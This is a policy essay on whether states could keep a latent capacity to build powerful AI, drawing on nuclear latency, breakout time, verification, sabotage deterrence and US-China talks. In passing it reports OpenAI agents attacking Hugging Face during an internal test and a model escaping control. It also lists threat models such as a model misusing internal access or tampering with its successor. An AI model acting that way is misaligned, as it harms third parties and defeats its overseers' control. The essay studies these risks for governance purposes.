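Latency is the ability to produce a weapon quickly without having produced it. A country with a large nuclear power industry can become latent without meaning to. Hedging means maintaining latency on purpose, as insurance. Albessard (2025) draws the same distinction in a study of Japan, treating latency as technical capability and hedging as political will.

In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether India, which had recently exploded a nuclear device, "had" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It doesn't really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, returned to the question and said a useful answer has to be a schedule of how many weapons a government could have ready by each date. The United States took about five years to build its first two.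 He thought India might by then need only a few weeks. The time between deciding to build a weapon and having a working one is called the breakout time.

Japan is the usual example of a latent nuclear state. In 1967 its prime minister renounced making, possessing or admitting nuclear weapons, and the country relies on American ones for protection. But it has facilities that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and plutonium is one of the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain. Hughes (2008) found that Japanese leaders had made sure domestic law would not seriously obstruct a weapons programme, although no one was leading the country towards one.

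Scholars disagree about whether Japan is deliberately keeping the option to build nuclear weapons. Samuels and Schoff note that Hughes rejects the term "nuclear hedging", while Mike Mochizuki thinks it made sense for Japan to keep the option. China has the same difficulty judging Japan, since it can observe the plants but not the intention behind them.

Samuels and Schoff credit the concept of hedging to Ariel Levite. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite tried to explain why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Part of his explanation is that many governments neither built the bomb nor gave it up for good. He mainly credits the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint. He also warns that some of these governments may yet change their minds.

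His explanation weakens the case for the United States copying Japan. Japan can wait partly because an ally already has nuclear weapons and has promised to protect it. The United States has no stronger ally that could protect it in the same way with AI.

### Does latency deter or provoke?

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes three ways a country without nuclear weapons might deter an attack. It can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, threaten to build one during a war and strike with it later, or benefit from an enemy's doubt about whether it already has one. He thinks latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having them, can make a country safer, but he calls the path "rife with obstacles".

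Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach collected data that can test such claims. Their dataset has 253 entries and covers all known plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium between 1939 and 2012. They found that other countries were less likely to start military disputes with latent states. Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design, looked at violent disputes and found no significant effect. They also found that the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on latent states, and concluded that latency invites coercion without deterring other countries.

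Neither result is conclusive, because countries don't acquire these plants at random. A government that expects conflict has more reason to want one, which could make latency look more dangerous than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because rich American allies are more likely to be able to afford a plant and less likely to be attacked. The finding about sanctions may apply to AI more directly, since the United States already restricts chip sales to China over what China might do with the chips.

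More latency doesn't always give a state more bargaining power. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied governments that used their nuclear programmes as bargaining chips. Such a government has to convince others that it will build the bomb if they refuse its demands and that it won't if they agree. As it gets closer to a bomb, others find the threat easier to believe but the promise harder. Volpe finds a "sweet spot" at about the point where a country can produce fissile material, which forms the explosive core of a bomb. Japan, for instance, used its civil nuclear programme to press Washington for the return of Okinawa.

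Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, argues that latent nuclear deterrence is most likely to succeed when a country can make fissile material, can reassure others that it isn't bent on arming, and has enough at stake for its threats to be credible. He considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed, because few foreigners suspect them of running a secret programme. The United States and China would struggle to reassure each other about AI, because many people in each country already suspect the other of racing.

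### Deterrence by the capacity to rebuild

In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers could scrap their weapons and deter one another through latency, their capacity to rebuild them. Suppose two rivals have both disarmed, and either could rebuild in eight weeks. If one cheats and the other notices quickly, the cheat will have only a short lead before its rival is also rearmed, so it might decide not to bother.

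*Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea of weaponless deterrence to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of nuclear facilities. Under the plan, a government that seized the facilities on its territory could expect others to seize those on theirs. Schell accepted in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, that if Russia broke a nuclear ban, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books complained that he had not explained who would preserve the peace or how.

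Schelling thought that a world without nuclear weapons would be worse than one with some. In any serious crisis, each government would expect the others to start rebuilding, so it would hurry to finish before them. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories or demand that they surrender. Schelling therefore expected governments to keep rebuilding plans on a "hair-trigger" and choose their targets in advance.

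The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that countries would disarm only after concluding that a few nuclear weapons are of little use for defeating armies, so they would have less reason to race to rebuild them or to panic if a rival did.

For AI, this disagreement depends on whether finishing a few weeks earlier gives a decisive advantage. Many people who say that America must build superintelligence believe it does, so they have to take Schelling's objection seriously. If they are wrong, latency is more stable, but a rival's superintelligence is also a weaker reason for America to build its own.

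### What would AI latency consist of?

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to propose latency for AI by name. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) comes close. It advises the leaders of any American government AGI project to "retain the option" of abandoning a fast build if they receive compelling evidence that they can't do it safely. They would need procedures for pausing in an emergency and plans for diplomacy with adversaries. But that project would already be under way, whereas a hedging state would stop by default and keep the option to continue.

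In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Volpe and Jane Vaynman propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, which is a different idea from latency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes other ideas borrowed from nuclear policy, such as a "Chips for Peace" plan for sharing the benefits of AI while controlling access to chips.

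A latent AI power would need most of the following:

- enough computing power to train the system and run it
- staff who have recently trained large models
- model weights that spies cannot copy
- safeguards, such as monitoring and shutdown procedures, that engineers have tested on weaker systems
- possibly a trained model without tools, outside connections or authority to act

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because it is expensive and takes a long time to acquire. Ford distinguishes between rebuilding capacity that a government maintains on purpose and capacity that is a by-product of civilian technology. The United States already has much of the second kind in AI, because its companies own the chips and employ the researchers. A government that wanted to stay able to build such AI without deploying it would mainly have to add security, tested safeguards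 and a legal way to take control in an emergency.

A trained model held in reserve has no good nuclear equivalent. Stored plutonium still has to be made into a bomb, while a finished model may need only an internet connection and an instruction. For AI, "latency" could therefore mean either being able to build a dangerous system or having one and not using it.

### Four places to stop

A state could stop at four points, and the later it stops, the shorter its breakout time.

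| Stopping point | What exists | What remains to be done | Main danger while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chips, staff and tested methods | Train the model, test it and connect it | The rival gets too far ahead |
| After training | A finished model that does no real work | Test it and connect it | Someone steals the weights, or the model escapes during a test |
| After internal use | A model that staff have used inside the builder's own network | Give it authority outside that network | It misuses its access or tampers with its successor |
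| After limited release | A model that a few chosen outsiders also use | Give it to more users, with more authority | It leaks, or a trusted user misuses it |

Stopping before training is the closest to what Japan does, and it is the only one of the four that avoids creating the dangerous system. A state that stops after limited release is hardly holding back, because it has already deployed the system. Stopping at internal use can also be risky, because a company might give a model access to its code, its computers and the training of the next model. Together, these could be more useful to a misaligned system than access to a million ordinary customers.

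### When is there enough time?

Hedging works only if the state can finish its system before the threat does unacceptable harm. Let *b* be the breakout time. Let *w* be the warning time, which runs from the state's decision to act until the threat arrives. Let *h* be the holding time, which is how long other defences can keep the harm tolerable after that. The condition is

*b < w + h*

Suppose intelligence agencies discover a rival's programme five months before its system is ready, and the government takes two months to believe them and decide what to do. That leaves three months of warning. Patched software, backups and supervised AI could hold out for another three, so the state has six months in total.

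The table compares this with two other cases. In the first, the rival's AI improves so suddenly that the state gets no warning and the other defences hold for only one month. In the second, the state still gets three months' warning, but better defences could hold for seven more, giving it ten months in total.

| Stopping point | Breakout time | 6 months available | 1 month available | 10 months available |
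|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| After training | 4 months | In time | Too late | In time |
| After internal use | 2 months | In time | Too late | In time |
| After limited release | Half a month | In time | In time | In time |

If ordinary defences can hold for only six months, the state has to train the model in advance and accept the risk of theft or escape, but if they can hold for ten, it can delay training. Ordinary defences therefore reduce the damage from an attack and also the need to have the dangerous system ready, since each extra month they hold gives the state another month to prepare it.

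A rogue agent may give no warning. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until six days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had ended, so *w* was zero. Against such an attack, hedging depends entirely on how long the victim can hold out. A hospital that can work from backups and paper records for two weeks gives its government two weeks to switch on something stronger.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

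OpenAI has done something partly similar with one model. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that the company would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI began rolling out two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

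This shows that a builder can withhold a dangerous ability and still sell the rest of the model, which costs much less than withholding the whole model. The breakout time is probably very short, since OpenAI could give more organisations access without training anything new.

But this is only partial latency, because OpenAI had deployed the model and the testers were already using the abilities that other customers couldn't. If the public and restricted versions share the same weights, a thief who copied them might be able to remove the refusals and use the restricted abilities too. OpenAI also plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards, so it is releasing the capability in stages rather than holding it back until a threat appears.

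The company came closer to stopping before release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But it released a successor within two months, and a company that needs revenue may find it hard to keep its best model unused for years.

### Theft and accidents

A model held in reserve is worth stealing because its weights, unlike a reactor design, are already a finished system. A state with poor security could spend billions of dollars on a model as a precaution and end up arming a rival. It could also lose control of the model while testing it, as OpenAI did in July.

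These dangers are a strong argument against stopping after training unless the weights are much better protected than they are at most companies today. They are a weaker argument against stopping before training, because there are no finished weights to steal. A rival could still steal the training methods, which would shorten its own breakout time.

### A hedge that looks like a race

A rival may not be able to tell a hedging state from one that is racing, because both buy chips, hire researchers and hide their best work. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression". Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, which have few uses, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspecting AI would mean looking into a country's military and economic secrets.

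Protecting a state's ability to build such AI can make the state look more threatening. Ford notes that a state which relies on rebuilding has to worry about losing the few facilities that the whole effort depends on. It would want spare facilities in several places. For AI, these would be extra data centres, which a rival could easily mistake for a bigger programme. If the state doesn't build them, the rival may be tempted to destroy the few it has, and some strategists want governments to threaten such sabotage openly.

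Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger comes from an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. Latency would prolong that period, so her argument counts against it even if nobody attacks. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

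Brundage has the better evidence so far, because haste contributed to the July breach. Kreps's argument also depends on competitors racing openly, and those who expect a decisive advantage have good reason to keep secrets. But her worry gives a hedging state a reason to say publicly where it has stopped and what would make it continue. Others may be unable to verify such a statement, but that is a separate problem.

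### No time to react

Hedging is least useful if AI suddenly begins to improve itself very quickly. The state then gets little warning, and the rival's AI keeps improving while the state catches up. If the rival's capability doubles every month, a state that needs four months to break out will face a system 16 times as capable as the one that prompted it to start. Even if the state meets the time condition, its finished defence might be too weak.

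Someone who expects such an explosion could conclude that the state must stop later, perhaps after internal use. The state would then have to keep a very capable system running in the conditions where it is most likely to lose control of that system. Stopping later also might not help, since a model in reserve goes out of date unless the state keeps training new ones, and a state that always trains the newest possible model is still racing. Latency therefore offers little protection against a fast explosion, and preventing the explosion would matter more than being ready for it.

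### Systems nobody has used

A state that keeps its defensive AI switched off will know less about it. Ford describes how the United States struggled to recover nuclear weapons skills that it had let lapse. It found it hard to resume making plutonium cores for bombs and, in the early 2000s, to remake an exotic material for the W-76 warhead, although it still had thousands of weapons and was officially committed to maintaining them. He also expects budgets to shrink when a programme has no results to show for its funding.

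Lost skills may be less of a problem in AI, because companies would go on training ordinary models and employing people with those skills. The larger problem is that the unused system, being more capable, may do things that no earlier model did, whereas a new warhead of an old design behaves much like the last one. The state would be using the system for the first time in an emergency, with officials demanding results and no time to investigate odd behaviour.

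A government would benefit from rehearsing a breakout every year with a weaker model on an isolated network, timing each step and checking that the shutdown procedures work. This would show whether a breakout could really be done in nine months. Rehearsals would not show how the stronger model behaves, so the plan should include time to test that model, even if this makes the breakout longer.

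## How do proposals for restraint answer "others will build it anyway"?

A state that keeps its AI in reserve is still exposed if a rival goes ahead, so anyone who proposes restraint has to say what would happen then. Some expect inspectors to catch the rival in time, and others would use sabotage to stop it. Amodei wants a lead long enough that a rival that cheated could not close it quickly. Others doubt that a rival would get far by itself, because it has mostly been copying the leader.

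### Restraint that inspectors can check

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. No country would have to stop alone under a worldwide ban, but the statement does not specify who would enforce one.

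Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the institute, had gone into more detail that March in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would allow powerful tools but not systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He would prevent such systems mainly through a legal cap on computation, set at 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ a second for running it. He answers the objection by arguing that a country wins nothing by building an AI it can't control, so each government has its own reason to stop.

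The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and leave people free to use today's safe applications. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. For someone who believes this, "others will build it anyway" is a reason to stop the others, since building it first would only bring the catastrophe forward. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks a careful builder could keep control.

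Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, which makes a large difference to inspectors. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. To finish within six months, a cheat would need roughly the following.

| Size of the training run | H100 chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations (MIRI's cap) | 160 | 0.2 megawatts |
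| 10²⁶ calculations | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ calculations (Aguirre's cap) | 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

A site that uses 220 megawatts shows up in satellite photographs and electricity grid data, while a room with 160 chips uses about as much power as a large supermarket. Aguirre's limit is therefore much easier to check, but it allows much more capable models. To make the lower limit workable, Scher and colleagues would require countries to register and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a banned training run.

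Any fixed cap on training computation becomes less effective as software improves. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, then in four years a run of 10²⁴ calculations will achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

### What inspectors could and could not see

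*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how states could check on one another if each assumed the others would try to cheat. It describes large-scale computing as a promising target for verification, although much of the necessary equipment has yet to be developed.

| What to check | How | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
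| Chips | Factory and sales records, counts on site | Smuggled chips, or chips from a secret factory |
| Data centres | Satellite images, heat, power use, visits | Small sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Devices on chips and cables, repeating part of a run | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Rate of self-improvement | No reliable method yet | Most of it, since it consists of ideas and code |

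The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 how inspectors might check a training run. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the owner would keep a record of the data and settings. An inspector could rerun a small part of the training to see whether it produced the same snapshot. If the snapshots differed, the owner would have to explain what the chips had been doing.

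Counting chips works best while a few companies make nearly all of them. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is many years behind, but the more chips China makes at home, the less an American official can learn from Nvidia's sales records. An agreement that depends on counting chips will therefore probably become harder to verify.

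Self-improvement is the hardest thing to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its agents are answering customers or designing the next model. The gains might also come from a few lines of code that any engineer could copy. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges a related difficulty in telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. Someone inside an AI company could measure how much research its models do and how fast results improve, but China and America would both have to let foreigners watch their best laboratories.

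Imperfect inspections would still discourage cheating. Suppose a country hides a data centre and inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it in each three-month period. The chance that it stays hidden for two years is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. If inspectors find it after six months, the other parties can resume their own work, especially if they have kept the ability to do so. The cheat then has a head start of six months at most. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a short lead matters, which is also disputed in arguments about the race itself.

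A country that refuses to sign, or keeps violating the treaty after inspectors catch it, is a harder case. Although the treaty Scher and colleagues propose depends on trust at the start, it would restrict such a country's access to chips and ultimately allow members to destroy its AI hardware by cyberattack or military force.

Advocates of restraint accept that the political will for an international agreement to limit autonomous AI does not exist. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The largest obstacle at present is therefore the US government's unwillingness, and better inspections would remove only some of its reasons for refusing.

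### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of restraint that requires no treaty. They argue that a rush for dominance endangers every state, because the leading state might lose control of its AI or use it against the others. Schmidt and Wang had both argued for racing before the paper.

Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so they expect the rival to wreck the project first. If every government knows this, none will try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and they think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. It would work in steps:

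1. Spies find out what a rival is building and how close it is.
2. If the project looks like a bid for dominance, saboteurs secretly spoil its training runs.
3. If that fails, cyberattacks disable its data centres.
4. As a last resort, missiles or bombs destroy them.

To keep this stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to announce in advance how they would respond to each action. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and enough openness about what happens inside the data centres to prevent a panic.

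The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in a 2025 article that superintelligence deterrence has an "observability problem". MAIM depends on spies judging an unfinished computer program, which is far less obvious than the attack that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of real bids but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly identify 45 and falsely accuse 95. If every accused project were sabotaged, about two-thirds of the targets would be projects that were not bids for dominance.

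It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, had begun across the industry. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an intelligence recursion and treat it as a way people could lose control. If MAIM already worked as described, some government should have reacted to Amodei's announcement, but there is no public evidence that anyone attacked an American data centre. Covert sabotage may have gone unnoticed. It seems more likely that China is not confident enough of the danger to risk a war over it, and a threat of attack does not deter if nobody expects a government to carry it out.

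The paper's historical examples are not very encouraging for deterrence either. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. An AI company that feared attack could likewise spread its work among many hidden or well-protected sites, which would make its progress harder to see and further sabotage harder to carry out.

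States make no promises under MAIM, so the equivalent of cheating is hiding a project. If the concealment works, other states find out too late to act. A government could also abuse MAIM by calling a successful foreign company a bid for dominance and attacking it for commercial reasons. One advantage of MAIM over a treaty is that it can deter a state that refuses to sign. But it gives a rogue agent no reason to hold back, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on controls over chips, model weights and misuse to address that threat.

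### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei's plan is for people who would like more time but do not trust China to give it to them. He calls it "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter that he links to in his September essay. Pacing means leaving time to align and test each model. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that at Anthropic they would have desks, badges and company laptops.
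2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The second step needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law.

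In the third step, Amodei answers "others will build it anyway" by arguing that American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese laboratories can keep advancing, according to The Indian Express. He would use tighter controls on chips, model theft and distillation to widen the American lead over three to five years, which he thinks would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. The first agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A shared limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves might follow. He considers a complete global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

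In November Amodei added five principles for an American law covering frontier companies. Diario TI describes them in some detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they begin training it and when they first use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
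- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** An agency could stop the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

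Amodei's November principles go further than his June proposal, which *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes as a power to keep dangerous models off the market. Under the November principles, the state could also step in before anyone outside the company had used the model. This is an improvement because models can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds, and the pacing principle will have little effect until someone sets them.

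The waiting period shows how slowing down reduces a lead. Suppose an American company takes six months to produce each generation of models, then waits 75 days, or two and a half months, before using it to build the next. A Chinese competitor that works at the same pace without waiting gains up to two and a half months per generation. At that rate, a three-month lead would disappear after little more than one generation, and an 18-month lead after about seven. The lead could shrink more slowly, because the American company could continue its research with older models during the wait. But the risk of losing the lead explains why Amodei combines pacing with chip controls, which he expects to lengthen it.

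They also explain why China might refuse. It would have to accept several years of growing inferiority in return for an offer to negotiate afterwards, when it would have less to bargain with. The Soviet Union rejected a similar offer in 1946, the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only once international controls were in place. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were closer to parity. The 1987 treaty that abolished their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles is a counterexample, because it followed an American deployment in Europe that had worried Moscow. Strength can therefore produce a bargain, but in 1987 both sides gave up missiles they already had. Amodei would have to offer China something comparable, such as access to chips, but he wants to hold firm on export controls.

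The other main objection is that the industry would be policing itself. Amodei agrees that voluntary promises are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He wants the law to require compliance, as it does in aviation. But until Congress acts, the companies decide what to do. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a wait of 14 days, at most a quarter of the wait he thinks the law should require. Diario TI adds that he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

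Zvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much effect. Companies could write risk reports that satisfied the law and revealed little. He complains that Anthropic itself already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it actually uses. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they are protecting their trade secrets. If that is right, the first step of the plan is already weaker in practice than on paper, and the later steps depend on it for verification.

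If a company cheats, embedded evaluators might notice, but at present they can only report it. The proposed law would let a regulator stop the training run. If China cheats on a later agreement, the United States would still be ahead and could speed up again. This protection is the plan's main attraction for Americans, but China is already behind, so it would have no similar protection if the United States cheated.

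### Going first without an agreement

The leader in AI development might also slow down without asking anyone else to. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that regulating American AI would not give China the lead, because Chinese developers depended heavily on research done abroad. If followers copy the leader's research, slowing the leader should slow them too.

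A leader can slow down to the speed its follower could manage alone without being overtaken, but it can fall behind if it stops. Suppose a follower is four months behind and can copy whatever the leader does, but would advance at only half the leader's usual speed if it had to make its own discoveries. If the leader stops for a year, the follower catches up after four months. In the remaining eight months, the follower makes as much progress as the leader used to make in four, so the leader ends the year four months behind. If the leader had halved its speed instead, the follower could have caught up but not overtaken it.

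Nobody knows what that speed is for China, though its chip shortage suggests a speed well below America's. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly in how far China could push the frontier by itself. But the evidence from 2023 is getting old, and Alibaba is now trying to make its models improve themselves. The race over Mythos partly supports both views. Anthropic's model gave Z.ai a target, but Z.ai soon claimed to have matched it even though Anthropic had not released it to the public. If Chinese developers need so little help to catch up, they may soon be able to advance the frontier themselves.

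The American renunciation of biological weapons is the best historical test of giving up a weapon before others do. On 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons and confine its biological research to defence. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons for all its members but did not provide for inspections.

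The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it. From the early 1970s it built up a weapons programme under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. American officials suspected the cause, and the Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

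So others did build it anyway, and the American example did not slow them. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence added to this distrust by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports that secret American work was continuing. A rival has little reason to reciprocate restraint that it can't see or has grounds to doubt.

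Yet the United States did not rebuild its biological weapons when it learned of the Soviet programme. It could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, and it could work on vaccines, detectors and protective clothing without making biological weapons. Nixon had also explained that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Because their effects were so hard to predict, they were of little use to a general. Premise 1 of the defensive-necessity argument was therefore true, since a rival had the weapon, but premise 3 was false, since countering it did not require having the same one.

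This is good evidence against the rule that a state must build whatever its rival builds. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a superintelligent system might disable the nuclear forces that made American restraint safe. AI also earns its builders a great deal of money, whereas the programme Nixon closed had no customers. The comparison works better for particular uses of AI that are hard to control and add little to existing defences, such as software that copies itself from one computer to another. A country could give those up alone and, if a rival cheated, respond with better security and other weapons.

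### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would begin talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent wanted a "protocol", above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments formally established the dialogue at their meeting in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American text calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI.

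In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, in addition to setting up the warning channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

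In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. One likely example is an agent that breaks into computers in the other country. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have taken the July attack for an American operation, and Washington would have had good reason to explain quickly that it was not.

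Bessent made the most substantial claim after the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This extends an understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of the new agreement in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which actions count as major.

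If one side hides an incident, the other may learn of it only when its own systems fail. If one side lets an AI launch a major attack, the other probably couldn't prove it, because the evidence would be in the attacker's software. Cautious military planners will therefore keep preparing for an opponent that breaks the understanding. The channel is more robust than the military pledge, because a government whose companies have lost control of an agent usually benefits from saying so before the victim retaliates.

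Nothing announced by the end of November limits how fast either country may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in data centres abroad. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.
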